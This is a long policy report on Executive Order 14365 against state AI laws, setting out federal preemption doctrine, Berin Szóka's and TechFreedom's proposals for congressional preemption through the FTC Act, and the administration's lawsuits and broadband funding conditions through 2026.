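# Berin Szóka on Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

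## What the order does and what can override a state law

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to counter state regulation of AI. By then, several states had passed AI laws on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency, but Congress had set no national standard. In the order, Trump argues that companies face "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and that this is hardest on start-ups (Federal Register, 2025). He wants a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot create one, and much of the dispute is about who has the power to do so.

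Berin Szóka is president of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank in Washington. He practiced telecommunications and internet law before founding TechFreedom in 2010 and now works from Europe, according to his author pages, Lawfare's *Berin Szóka* and Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*. TechFreedom calls itself nonprofit and nonpartisan. A watchdog profile, InfluenceWatch's *TechFreedom*, describes it as libertarian-leaning and names Google and Facebook among its supporters, which is relevant to its case against state AI laws. In TechFreedom's September 2025 press release, *States Shouldn't Diverge from Modern FTC Case Law, Especially on AI*, Szóka said he wants Congress to preempt state law as applied to AI and let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer protection law instead. He also co-signed two filings that oppose preemption through agencies. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025),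 in *Request for Information*, wrote that preemption "must come from Congress, not the FCC". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, opposed on free speech grounds a statement the order required from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

### Two defeats in Congress

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). The moratorium covered state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and many critics worried about its effect on ordinary consumer protection law (Szóka, Sayyed and Jung, *Request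 for Information on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects*, 2025). Later that year the White House and the technology industry pressed Congress to put preemption into the annual defense policy bill, but that also failed (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*).

According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft of the order leaked on 20 November, and the White House then apparently paused it while Congress made its second attempt. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found that the signed order differs from the draft mostly in tone. The draft attacked Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols, and it dismissed talk of catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed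 order keeps the criticism of Colorado but drops the criticism of SB 53 and the remark about catastrophic risk.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces a state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) describe the forms preemption takes in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress.

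Express preemption is the simplest kind. Congress writes a statute barring states from regulating a subject, and courts then decide how far the ban extends. The moratorium would have worked this way. Field preemption applies without an explicit ban when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court has found it impossible to obey both laws even where a company could have avoided the conflict by pulling its product from the market.

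All of these depend on what Congress intended. The Court has applied a presumption against preemption, though inconsistently. Under this presumption, federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless displacing them was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". A federal agency can also preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress.

The dormant Commerce Clause is a separate doctrine that can override a state law without any federal statute or regulation. Courts have inferred it from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. It bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it unduly. A state that imposed heavy duties on out-of-state AI developers and exempted its own would probably break this rule. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike is much harder to attack. Under *Pike v.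 Bruce Church* (1970), the challenger must show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Bullock reads *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) as confining the doctrine mostly to purposeful discrimination.

### Why an executive order does not do it

In an executive order, a president announces policy and instructs the officials who work for him, who do not include state legislators or judges. President George W. Bush tried to bind state courts in a dispute that the Supreme Court decided in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that 51 Mexican nationals convicted in American courts were entitled to have their cases reviewed, because nobody had told them of their right to consular help. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas declined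 to reopen one of the cases, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the memorandum did not preempt the state's limits on repeat petitions, since a president's power to act "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself."

That case turned partly on a treaty, so it is not a perfect match, but the principle about presidential power is general. (The lawyer who argued it for Texas was Ted Cruz. As a senator he later backed the moratorium, and he stood in the Oval Office while Trump signed the order.)

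Trump's order attempts less than Bush's memorandum did. It does not declare any state law void, and its closing section requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) advised the firm's clients that the order does not have the force of law and is not self-executing. Its effect depends on what the agencies do next and whether they have the power to do it.

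### The provisions and the authority each one needs

**Lawsuits.** Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, solely to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's one-sentence policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". A court can't strike down a state law for conflicting with that policy, so the task force needs a legal ground from outside the order. Trump named two, the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption by existing federal regulations, and left the Attorney General free to look for others.

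The order adds nothing to the department's powers here, as IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* pointed out. Bullock expected the department to find few good cases, because there was little federal AI regulation for state laws to conflict with and any company that a state law hurt could already have sued on the same theory. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that courts should not hear the department's Commerce Clause challenges to non-discriminatory laws, because the Constitution leaves Congress to decide whether state AI rules interfere too much with national policy.

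Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones. These must at least include laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also name state laws he thinks helpful. Publishing the evaluation takes little legal authority because it binds nobody, and the order cites an existing statute for it. But the task force can use the list of onerous laws to pick targets, and a state with a law on that list can lose money.

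Section 5 of the order requires the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress created the $42.45 billion program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet, and non-deployment funds are the money left over once states have paid for building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that these funds will exceed $21 billion.

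It is doubtful how far federal law allows this condition. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money, and the department would need authority in the BEAD statute to withhold a state's share because of its AI laws. The condition would also have to meet the limits that courts apply to federal grant conditions under the Spending Clause. In the order, Trump justifies the condition on the grounds that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband itself. Bullock called this "a hard argument to take seriously", and it is difficult to see how a transparency rule for AI developers would prevent companies from laying cable.

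**Other grants.** The same section tells every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, for which the agency has some choice over who gets the money. Each agency must decide, with no deadline, whether it can require a state either to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one during the grant. This authority would vary by grant, depending on how much freedom Congress gave the agency. Discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year, so even a small part of them would matter to a state budget.

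A state can keep its law and go without the money, so none of this is preemption. Bullock still thought Section 5 was the part of the order most likely to change what states do, especially smaller conservative states with large rural populations, which need the broadband funds more than California or New York does.

Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman must do this within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list. This comes closest to preemption in the strict sense, because a valid federal regulation overrides state law. But the FCC would need authority from Congress over AI developers, and Dunstan, Szóka and Jung argued six weeks before the signing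 that it has none.

**A statement on deception.** Section 7 gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement must explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is conflict preemption, meaning that a company could not obey both the FTC Act and a state law that forced it to deceive its customers. In *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026), Szóka's colleague Andy Jung observed that the Act does not expressly preempt state law and plainly does not occupy the field, since every state has its own consumer protection law, which leaves only conflict preemption. A policy statement is also non-binding, so even if it were persuasive, overriding a state law would still take a court or a formal rule. The FTC did not publish a proposed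 version until July 2026.

Under Section 8, two White House advisers, one for AI and cryptocurrency and the other for science and technology, prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. They need no special authority to write it. The recommendation has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it, in which case the law could expressly preempt state laws in the ordinary way.

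### The exceptions cover only the recommendation

Section 8 also contains the order's exceptions. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), the state's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

The exceptions limit only what the two advisers may propose to Congress, and the sections on lawsuits and funding contain nothing similar. The Attorney General could therefore sue over a state's rules on chatbots for children, and the Commerce Department could put the same rules on its list, without breaching the order. Many people nevertheless took the exceptions to mean that the order spares child-safety laws altogether. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, encouraged that impression at the signing. Hendrix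 (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that." Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, pointed out these limits in a post that appears as the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, and he accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors about them. Officials may still choose to leave child-safety laws alone, but Bullock doubted that a blanket policy of doing so would last, since states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety measures.

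### A company in Colorado on 12 December 2025

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and some of its customers are in Colorado. Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado law that Trump singled out in the order, requires developers and users of such systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to keep extensive records of their efforts. When Trump signed the order, the law had not taken effect, and the company was preparing to comply with it.

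The company's legal position was the same the day after the signing as it had been before. Congress had passed no statute barring Colorado from regulating AI, and there was no body of federal AI regulation extensive enough to displace state law. There was also no obvious conflict between state and federal law, because the company could guard against discrimination without deceiving its customers. The Colorado law covers only "unlawful" discrimination, and Bullock found nothing in it that requires a false output. No court had held that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily. The task force did not exist yet, and the Commerce Department had published no list.

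The company therefore had to keep preparing, as Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* advised businesses subject to state AI laws to do. Stopping would have meant relying on a lawsuit that nobody had filed. A federal court did block enforcement of the Colorado law in April 2026, as Jung recounted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), but in a lawsuit that an AI company, X.AI, had filed and the Justice Department had joined.

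## Before the order: preemption by Congress, not by agencies

TechFreedom opposed state AI regulation well before the order, but at first it did not ask for preemption. In August 2024 it joined seven other groups, including the R Street Institute and the Chamber of Progress, in urging California Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause mass casualties or other critical harms. The letter, which the trade association NetChoice (2024) posted, lists only organizations as signatories, so it is evidence of TechFreedom's position but not of Szóka's own words.

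The coalition mainly objected that the bill regulated how developers build models instead of how people misuse them. The groups argued that developers cannot control everything their users do, and that the legislature was already advancing bills aimed directly at the misusers. They called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet caused a mass-casualty event with a general-purpose AI model. They also cited a study which concluded that language models could not acquire new skills on their own, though that finding was about the much weaker models of 2024. Finally, the bill's coverage depended partly on the "average market prices of cloud compute", which the groups thought almost impossible to determine because cloud contracts are full of custom prices and discounts.

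The groups did not claim that California lacked the power to pass the bill or that Congress should set the rules instead. They quoted eight of California's members of Congress, but only on what developers can control. They also pointed Newsom to the legislature's other bills, which assumed that a state could legislate on AI misuse. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a new version, SB 53, a year later. A veto doesn't stop a legislature from passing another bill, which may help explain why TechFreedom started looking to Congress.

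TechFreedom argued for federal preemption in April 2025, in comments to a House working group on privacy. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2025) asked Congress to preempt state AI frameworks, including state rules on automated decisions, in any federal privacy law it passed. He argued that because AI companies sell nationwide, one state's rule ends up binding all of them, and that in California alone eighteen new AI laws had taken effect that January. He also thought that states lacked the capacity to regulate such a fast-moving technology. TechFreedom supported preempting state privacy law before it took an interest in AI, and Jung cites comments it made to the Commerce Department in 2018. He wanted much less regulation as well as uniform rules, with Congress restricting AI companies' data practices only where they cause "concrete harms to consumer privacy."

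### Szóka's proposal of September 2025

Szóka made his proposal that September, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The Justice Department and the White House's National Economic Council had asked the public to identify state laws that harm the national economy. Szóka and his colleagues focused their reply on the general consumer protection laws that every state already has, and said little about new AI statutes.

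They thought these laws would matter more for AI than they had for most internet services. Section 230 of the Communications Act shields a website from liability for content that its users create, so courts have had little practice in applying consumer protection law to online services. A chatbot writes at least part of each answer, so in their view Section 230 does not protect its maker.

People often call the state laws "Baby FTC Acts" because they resemble the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but Szóka and colleagues listed several differences. Thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to interpret the state act consistently with federal case law. Twenty do not, and courts in only five of those treat federal cases as persuasive. Consumers can sue under every state act but not under the FTC Act. Most states allow statutory, triple or punitive damages, and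 most do not require plaintiffs to show they relied on the deceptive statement.

Going by these figures, legal doctrine varies less from state to state than the word "patchwork" suggests, since most states already follow the federal cases. States differ more in who can sue and how much they can win.

Szóka and his colleagues wanted Congress to replace these laws, for AI services, with a category of violations under Section 5 of the FTC Act that state attorneys general would enforce. In TechFreedom's release, Szóka noted that Congress had already set up similar arrangements for children's privacy, spam and online shopping. He and his colleagues drew on a privacy bill for the details, which the Obama administration drafted in 2015 and Congress never passed.

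An attorney general could sue if a violation harmed a substantial number of the state's residents, but only in federal court. Consumers could not sue. At least 30 days before suing, the attorney general would have to send the FTC the full complaint and nearly all the important evidence. The FTC could then join the case, take it over or let the state go ahead alone. In an emergency the state could ask for a faster review. Courts would have to give "substantial weight" to the FTC's reading of the law, which Szóka and colleagues considered essential for consistency. They wanted the FTC involved before a state sued because a company often settles or changes its product as soon as it is sued, even if the suit is weak.

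States could not seek civil penalties over novel AI practices. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are broad terms, and a company trying something new may not know in advance what they forbid. That is why Congress has generally let the FTC seek penalties only from companies that break a specific rule or order, and in 2010 it dropped a proposal to widen that power.

The 2015 draft allowed states to seek only injunctions, but most lawyers then assumed that an injunction could include refunds. The Supreme Court rejected that assumption in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), so Congress would now have to authorize refunds explicitly. Szóka and colleagues left the choice to Congress, though they saw "good reason" to make consumers whole.

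They also borrowed a technology-neutrality rule that would bar the FTC from requiring a company to use any particular product or technology. They endorsed a broader neutrality too, agreeing that consumer protection law should apply to AI "no less than any other technology". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, under which a company that lied about the accuracy of an AI accountant would be exempt from the state law and private lawsuits that a human accountant would face for the same lie.

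The 2015 draft left the states' general consumer protection laws in place. Szóka and colleagues would preempt those laws, at least for AI services that operate nationwide or have more than a certain number of users (they did not suggest a number). The scope is also unclear because in one sentence they propose to preempt "state consumer protection law" and in the next "the application of state laws to AI services", which could cover much more.

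Attorneys general would keep their powers to investigate, but with new limits. Szóka and colleagues worried that states were already using consumer protection law to influence what AI models say. They wanted to let the FTC intervene in investigations and, ideally, to make it easier for companies to raise First Amendment objections in federal court.

### A false accuracy claim under present law and under the proposal

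Suppose a company sells an AI tax assistant nationwide for $100 a year and advertises that the assistant makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of returns. In the company's own tests, the error rate was 15%. In one state, 10,000 people have bought the assistant.

Under present law, the FTC can sue for deception and get an order to stop, but it generally can't get a civil penalty for a first violation. The state attorney general can sue under the state's own act, and several states allow civil penalties. Customers can also sue. In most states they would not have to prove that they relied on the 1% claim, and they might win more than they paid. If a court treated the full price as each customer's loss and the state allowed triple damages, the 10,000 customers together could recover $3 million. The company would face similar legal risks in every state where it has customers.

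Under Szóka's scheme, the attorney general sends the complaint and the test results to the FTC, waits 30 days and sues in federal court. The case is easy because a false claim about a product's accuracy is a standard example of deception. The court orders the company to stop. Customers get back up to $1 million if Congress has authorized refunds, but nothing if it has authorized only injunctions. The company has a single legal standard to follow and owes much less money.

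The fair notice argument is weak in a case like this, because no company needs a federal rule to know that it shouldn't misreport its own test results. Szóka and colleagues made the argument about novel practices, but the 2015 wording they broadly endorsed would also stop states from seeking penalties for ordinary lies.

### The case against the FCC

Szóka's plan needed an act of Congress, but the Trump administration was already looking for a way to preempt state AI laws without one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act of 1934. TechFreedom responded in an October filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. James Dunstan, the group's senior counsel, was the lead author, and Szóka co-signed it. TechFreedom's release quotes Dunstan on the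 FCC but does not quote Szóka.

Dunstan and colleagues began with the rule that an agency needs authority from Congress to preempt state law, citing *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio. The few security powers Congress added also concern networks and the devices that connect to or interfere with them.

AI does not fit within this. A 2020 federal statute defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, without mentioning networks. An AI system can run entirely inside one data center. Many systems send their output over the internet, but Dunstan and colleagues compared this to shipping produce by highway, which does not let the Department of Transportation regulate farming.

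The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary" authority, meaning power to regulate outside its direct remit to carry out a duty that Congress gave it. Courts have insisted that the FCC identify such a duty. In 2005 a federal appeals court blocked FCC rules meant to stop people from copying television broadcasts, because the rules seemed "ancillary to nothing". In 2010 the same court held that a general statement of policy by Congress is not enough to support ancillary authority.

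Heavy use of a network also does not bring a company under the FCC's authority. Dunstan and colleagues cite an estimate that Netflix accounts for as much as 15% of the world's internet traffic. But the FCC has declined to regulate Netflix and other "edge providers", which offer content or applications over networks that other companies run, even in the years when it regulated broadband companies most heavily. TechFreedom considers AI another edge service and argues that the FCC's only role regarding AI is to protect communications networks from AI that might disrupt them.

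### Carr's reading of Section 253

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr believed Congress might already have given the FCC the power to preempt state AI laws. Section 253 of the Communications Act bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity from providing a telecommunications service, and it directs the FCC to preempt them. At an industry conference in the fall of 2025, Carr said states and cities might be regulating some AI services too heavily and the FCC might be able to help. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* reported that he also cited Section 332, which covers mobile services.

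On 30 September the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. In it, the agency noted that AI was starting to play a bigger role in providing communications services and asked whether state laws limiting AI were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications.

Dunstan and colleagues replied to Carr that anyone who invokes Section 253 must show that a state law directly affects telecommunications service, and that higher costs alone may not be enough. They added that courts have let states regulate much of what carriers do, including advertising, billing and late fees. Their most important reply was that AI is not telecommunications, which the act defines as transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A chatbot doesn't meet that definition because the user gets back something different from what she typed.

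That is a good answer to any claim that a chatbot is a telecommunications service, but the FCC also asked about AI that telephone and internet carriers use to run their own services. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use Section 253 and to include AI for tasks such as fraud detection and call routing in its inquiry. If a state banned carriers from using AI to route calls, a carrier could make a respectable argument under Section 253, but it would need evidence that the ban materially limited its ability to offer service.

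Even if the carrier won, the ruling would cover only the use of AI in providing telecommunications. Colorado's rules on hiring software and California's on advanced models would stay in force. Dunstan and colleagues do not rule out such narrow preemption, since they limit their claim to state laws "that do not directly impact communications networks".

People with very different politics agreed that Carr's theory was weak. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, wrote that it "isn't even a close call". Spiwak wants a single national framework, as Szóka does, but wrote in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. His main precedent concerns a Missouri law that barred cities from offering telecommunications services. The FCC disliked the law, but in 2001 it reluctantly concluded that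 Section 253 gave it no power to override it. The Supreme Court agreed in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), without deciding whether municipal service was a good idea.

Section 332 doesn't seem to help Carr either. As Spiwak reads it, Congress itself barred states from regulating mobile service rates or market entry, and left "other terms and conditions" to them. He also warned that stretching the Communications Act to preempt AI laws could greatly expand the FCC's powers, which should worry anyone who opposes state AI laws because they want less regulation.

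The inquiry has not led to any preemption of AI laws. In June 2026 the FCC followed it with proposed rules in *Build America* (2026). The four main proposals are a 120-day deadline for permits, a limit on fees, a rule for counting payments in kind, and a ban on extra requirements for cables that also carry other services. Carr's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) discussed permits and fees but did not mention state AI laws. Reply comments were due on 5 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026).

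The FCC may lack authority even for these rules. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, observed that the text of Section 253 seems to let the agency strike down state and local requirements case by case, but not whole categories at once. If she is right, a blanket ruling against state AI laws would fail for that reason too.

Trump's order separately tasked Carr with the proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models. The next day, Carr said the FCC would open it, Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. In January 2026 he told Congress that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), dated 29 November, includes no FCC action among the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws.

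### The attorneys general's objection

State attorneys general made much the same legal case against the FCC as TechFreedom had. Six days after Trump signed the order, 23 of them, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, filed *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), which relies on the same definition of telecommunications and cites the same 1986 precedent. Like TechFreedom, they told the FCC to leave the decision to Congress, but many of them did not want Congress to preempt state law either. A month earlier, 36 attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose the preemption provision proposed for the defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

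On practical grounds, the attorneys general objected that preemption would harm the states' interest in protecting their residents. They listed state laws on deepfakes, AI-generated explicit images, AI scams and false endorsements. They also listed laws that require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, restrict software that sets rents, or let people opt out of important automated decisions. The attorneys general also feared that companies could use AI as a defense against ordinary consumer protection suits. Nineteen states opposed preemption again in the state attorneys general's *Reply Comments* (2026), filed in a parallel FCC proceeding on wireless networks.

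Szóka's scheme addresses part of this objection. The federal ban on deception would replace the state laws, and attorneys general could still enforce it, so using AI would be no defense to fraud. Section 5 clearly covers scams and false endorsements by businesses. It might also cover a chatbot that poses as a human, although the state would have to prove that the chatbot was likely to mislead consumers, whereas now it only has to show that a disclosure is missing.

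The scheme covers much less of what the other laws on the list do. Section 5 applies to commerce, so it would not cover a voter who posts a fake video of a candidate. It gives nobody a right to opt out of an automated decision about a job or a loan, and Jung had asked Congress to preempt state rules on automated decisions. Rent-setting software is mainly a competition problem, and there Szóka and colleagues asked only that states interpret their laws in line with federal precedent. Many of these statutes might survive if Congress preempted only state consumer protection law, but some would disappear with no federal substitute if it preempted every state law as applied to AI services.

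Attorneys general would also lose some control over their own cases, because the FTC could take over a suit and settle it for less than the state wanted. This would matter a great deal to a state that distrusts the administration in power. Private lawsuits could not make up for this because the scheme abolishes them. Szóka and colleagues acknowledged that attorneys general lack the resources to police every business in their states. But they argued that private suits do more harm than good against the large national companies the FTC oversees, an argument that depends on the FTC being willing to act.

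They proposed that Congress do "something simple now" and left any further federal rules for AI to legislation it might eventually pass. A state could therefore lose its law on automated decisions well before Congress wrote a replacement, if Congress ever did.

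## After the signing: lawsuits, funding conditions and Congress

Szóka wanted Congress to act first, but Trump started with lawsuits and funding threats, which he has now had a year to try. Szóka seems to have made no public statement on the order itself, so this report can only compare his earlier filings with what the administration has done since.

### The commerce theory

One ground Trump gave the task force for challenging state AI laws was that they unlawfully burden interstate commerce. In the order, he complains that states sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Bullock traces the legal argument to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and set out the argument in September 2025.

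The argument is most persuasive against laws on how companies build models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If New York requires a safety procedure during development, the developer can't follow it for New Yorkers alone, so customers in Texas help pay for a rule they had no vote on. A second state could then require a different procedure. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, are unlikely to deliver the safety benefits their sponsors promise. If so, the law imposes a real burden for almost no benefit, and the *Pike* test is meant to invalidate laws of that kind.

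Jung had made the same economic complaint, but he asked Congress to act, as Szóka later did. In a dormant Commerce Clause case, a judge must decide alone whether the burden is too heavy.

*Pike* was an easy case. Arizona required a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. The company already used a packing plant 31 miles away in California, and complying would have meant spending about $200,000 on a new one. Arizona's only reason was to protect and enhance its growers' reputation. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, but noted that the case did not involve safety, where it had long accepted local regulation. State AI laws are mostly defended on grounds much closer to safety than to the reputation of local producers.

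*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* is a closer match. California banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the cost fell mainly on farmers in other states. The producers made much the same argument that AI companies make now, and they lost. All nine justices agreed that a state law isn't automatically invalid because it affects business in other states. So Trump's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders is not enough to win a case.

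Justice Neil Gorsuch thought judges had no way to weigh a producer's costs against a voter's moral objection to cruelty, and wrote that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives." Only two other justices joined him on that point. Six preserved the *Pike* test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with Gorsuch that the costs and benefits could not be compared.

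So the vote was better for future challengers than Bullock's reading of the majority opinion suggests. An AI company might have an easier time than the pork producers, since both sides of the dispute would be about practical effects, namely how much compliance costs and how much it reduces the risk of harm. But nobody can measure the reduction in risk well. Bullock expects courts to leave the question to legislatures, which seems more likely, and points out that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by a large majority.

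The theory is also weaker against California than against most states. Several of the largest AI developers are based there, so SB 53 falls heavily on companies that can lobby the legislature that passed it. Colorado and New York are better targets because more of the companies they regulate are based elsewhere.

### What the Justice Department argued in court

The department relied on a different part of the Constitution when it first went to court against a state AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law on 9 April 2026, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

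In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) said the Colorado law violates the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. The department objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which it considered equivalent to forcing them to discriminate. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. The release does not mention interstate commerce.

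For the government, this argument has a big advantage over the commerce theory because it doesn't require a judge to estimate national compliance costs or depend on any federal AI regulation. The objection to the diversity exemption is the stronger half, because there the state openly treats some discrimination as acceptable. Accepting the other half would mean ruling that restrictions on practices with unjustified unequal effects are themselves discriminatory. That would reach far beyond AI, because federal employment law has contained such restrictions since the 1970s.

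The equal protection argument is also useless against most of the laws the White House dislikes, because SB 53 and the laws on chatbots and deepfakes have nothing to do with race or sex. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a lawyers' note by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, suggested that the department's move could encourage challenges to other states' laws. Those challengers would mostly need other grounds, however.

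Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a court blocked enforcement of Colorado's law in April and that the state had repealed it by July. Repeal usually leaves a court with nothing to decide, so the equal protection theory may never get a full ruling in Colorado.

Colorado's politicians had wanted a way out of the state's AI law for some time before the order, though the lawsuit probably helped bring about the repeal. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, criticized the law even though he had signed it, and Bullock notes that Polis was willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of it. The legislature had also postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 before Trump signed the order. Colorado might have fought much harder to keep the law if its politicians had believed in it.

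Minnesota has defended its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026 and bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic fake nudes of identifiable people. Penalties run up to $500,000. xAI sued in July on free speech grounds and complained that a company can be liable for an image it neither knew about nor intended. The company says it already forbids such images, and it has sued users who allegedly got around its safeguards.

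On 18 August, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a case without becoming a party. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department took no position on whether the law should be blocked for now. The department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

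In September a district judge refused to block the law because xAI had waited too long to ask and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. But on 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This win for xAI is temporary and doesn't settle whether the law violates the First Amendment.

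Minnesota says it passed the ban partly to combat child sexual abuse material made with AI products. The department criticized the law despite Sacks's assurance about child safety, so Mock's warning about the order's exceptions looks justified.

Szóka's published reasoning is closer to the Minnesota suit than to the Colorado one. He and his colleagues also based their worry about states influencing what AI models say on the First Amendment, though they were writing about investigations and xAI was challenging a statute. Their argument doesn't show whether Szóka thinks Minnesota's ban goes too far, because a rule against fake nudes of real people raises different questions from pressure on a chatbot's political answers.

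In both cases xAI sued first and the department came in later, which supports Bullock's doubt that companies needed the department's help. The department has since created another AI task force with a different job, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The broadband money

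The funding threat can affect state legislation even if no court ever rules on whether it is lawful. A governor may veto an AI bill for fear of losing several hundred million dollars.

It depends, however, on the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reported on 5 March that the list was due within a week. The order set the same deadline for a notice explaining the broadband condition. It is unclear whether the department has published either. The FCC's deadline for acting on AI disclosure runs from the list's publication, so its apparent inaction could mean that no list has been published or that the agency is late.

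Congress nearly approved a milder version of the condition in 2025. The last drafts of the moratorium offered states a share of $500 million in new broadband money and put existing BEAD funds at risk only for states that accepted a share. Trump's condition applies even to states that have accepted no new money, so the administration is claiming, without a statute, more power than Congress was prepared to grant.

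States would have a good precedent if they sued. In 2025 the Transportation Department told states that they had to help enforce immigration law to keep their transport grants. In November of that year, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, under which Congress attaches conditions to federal money.

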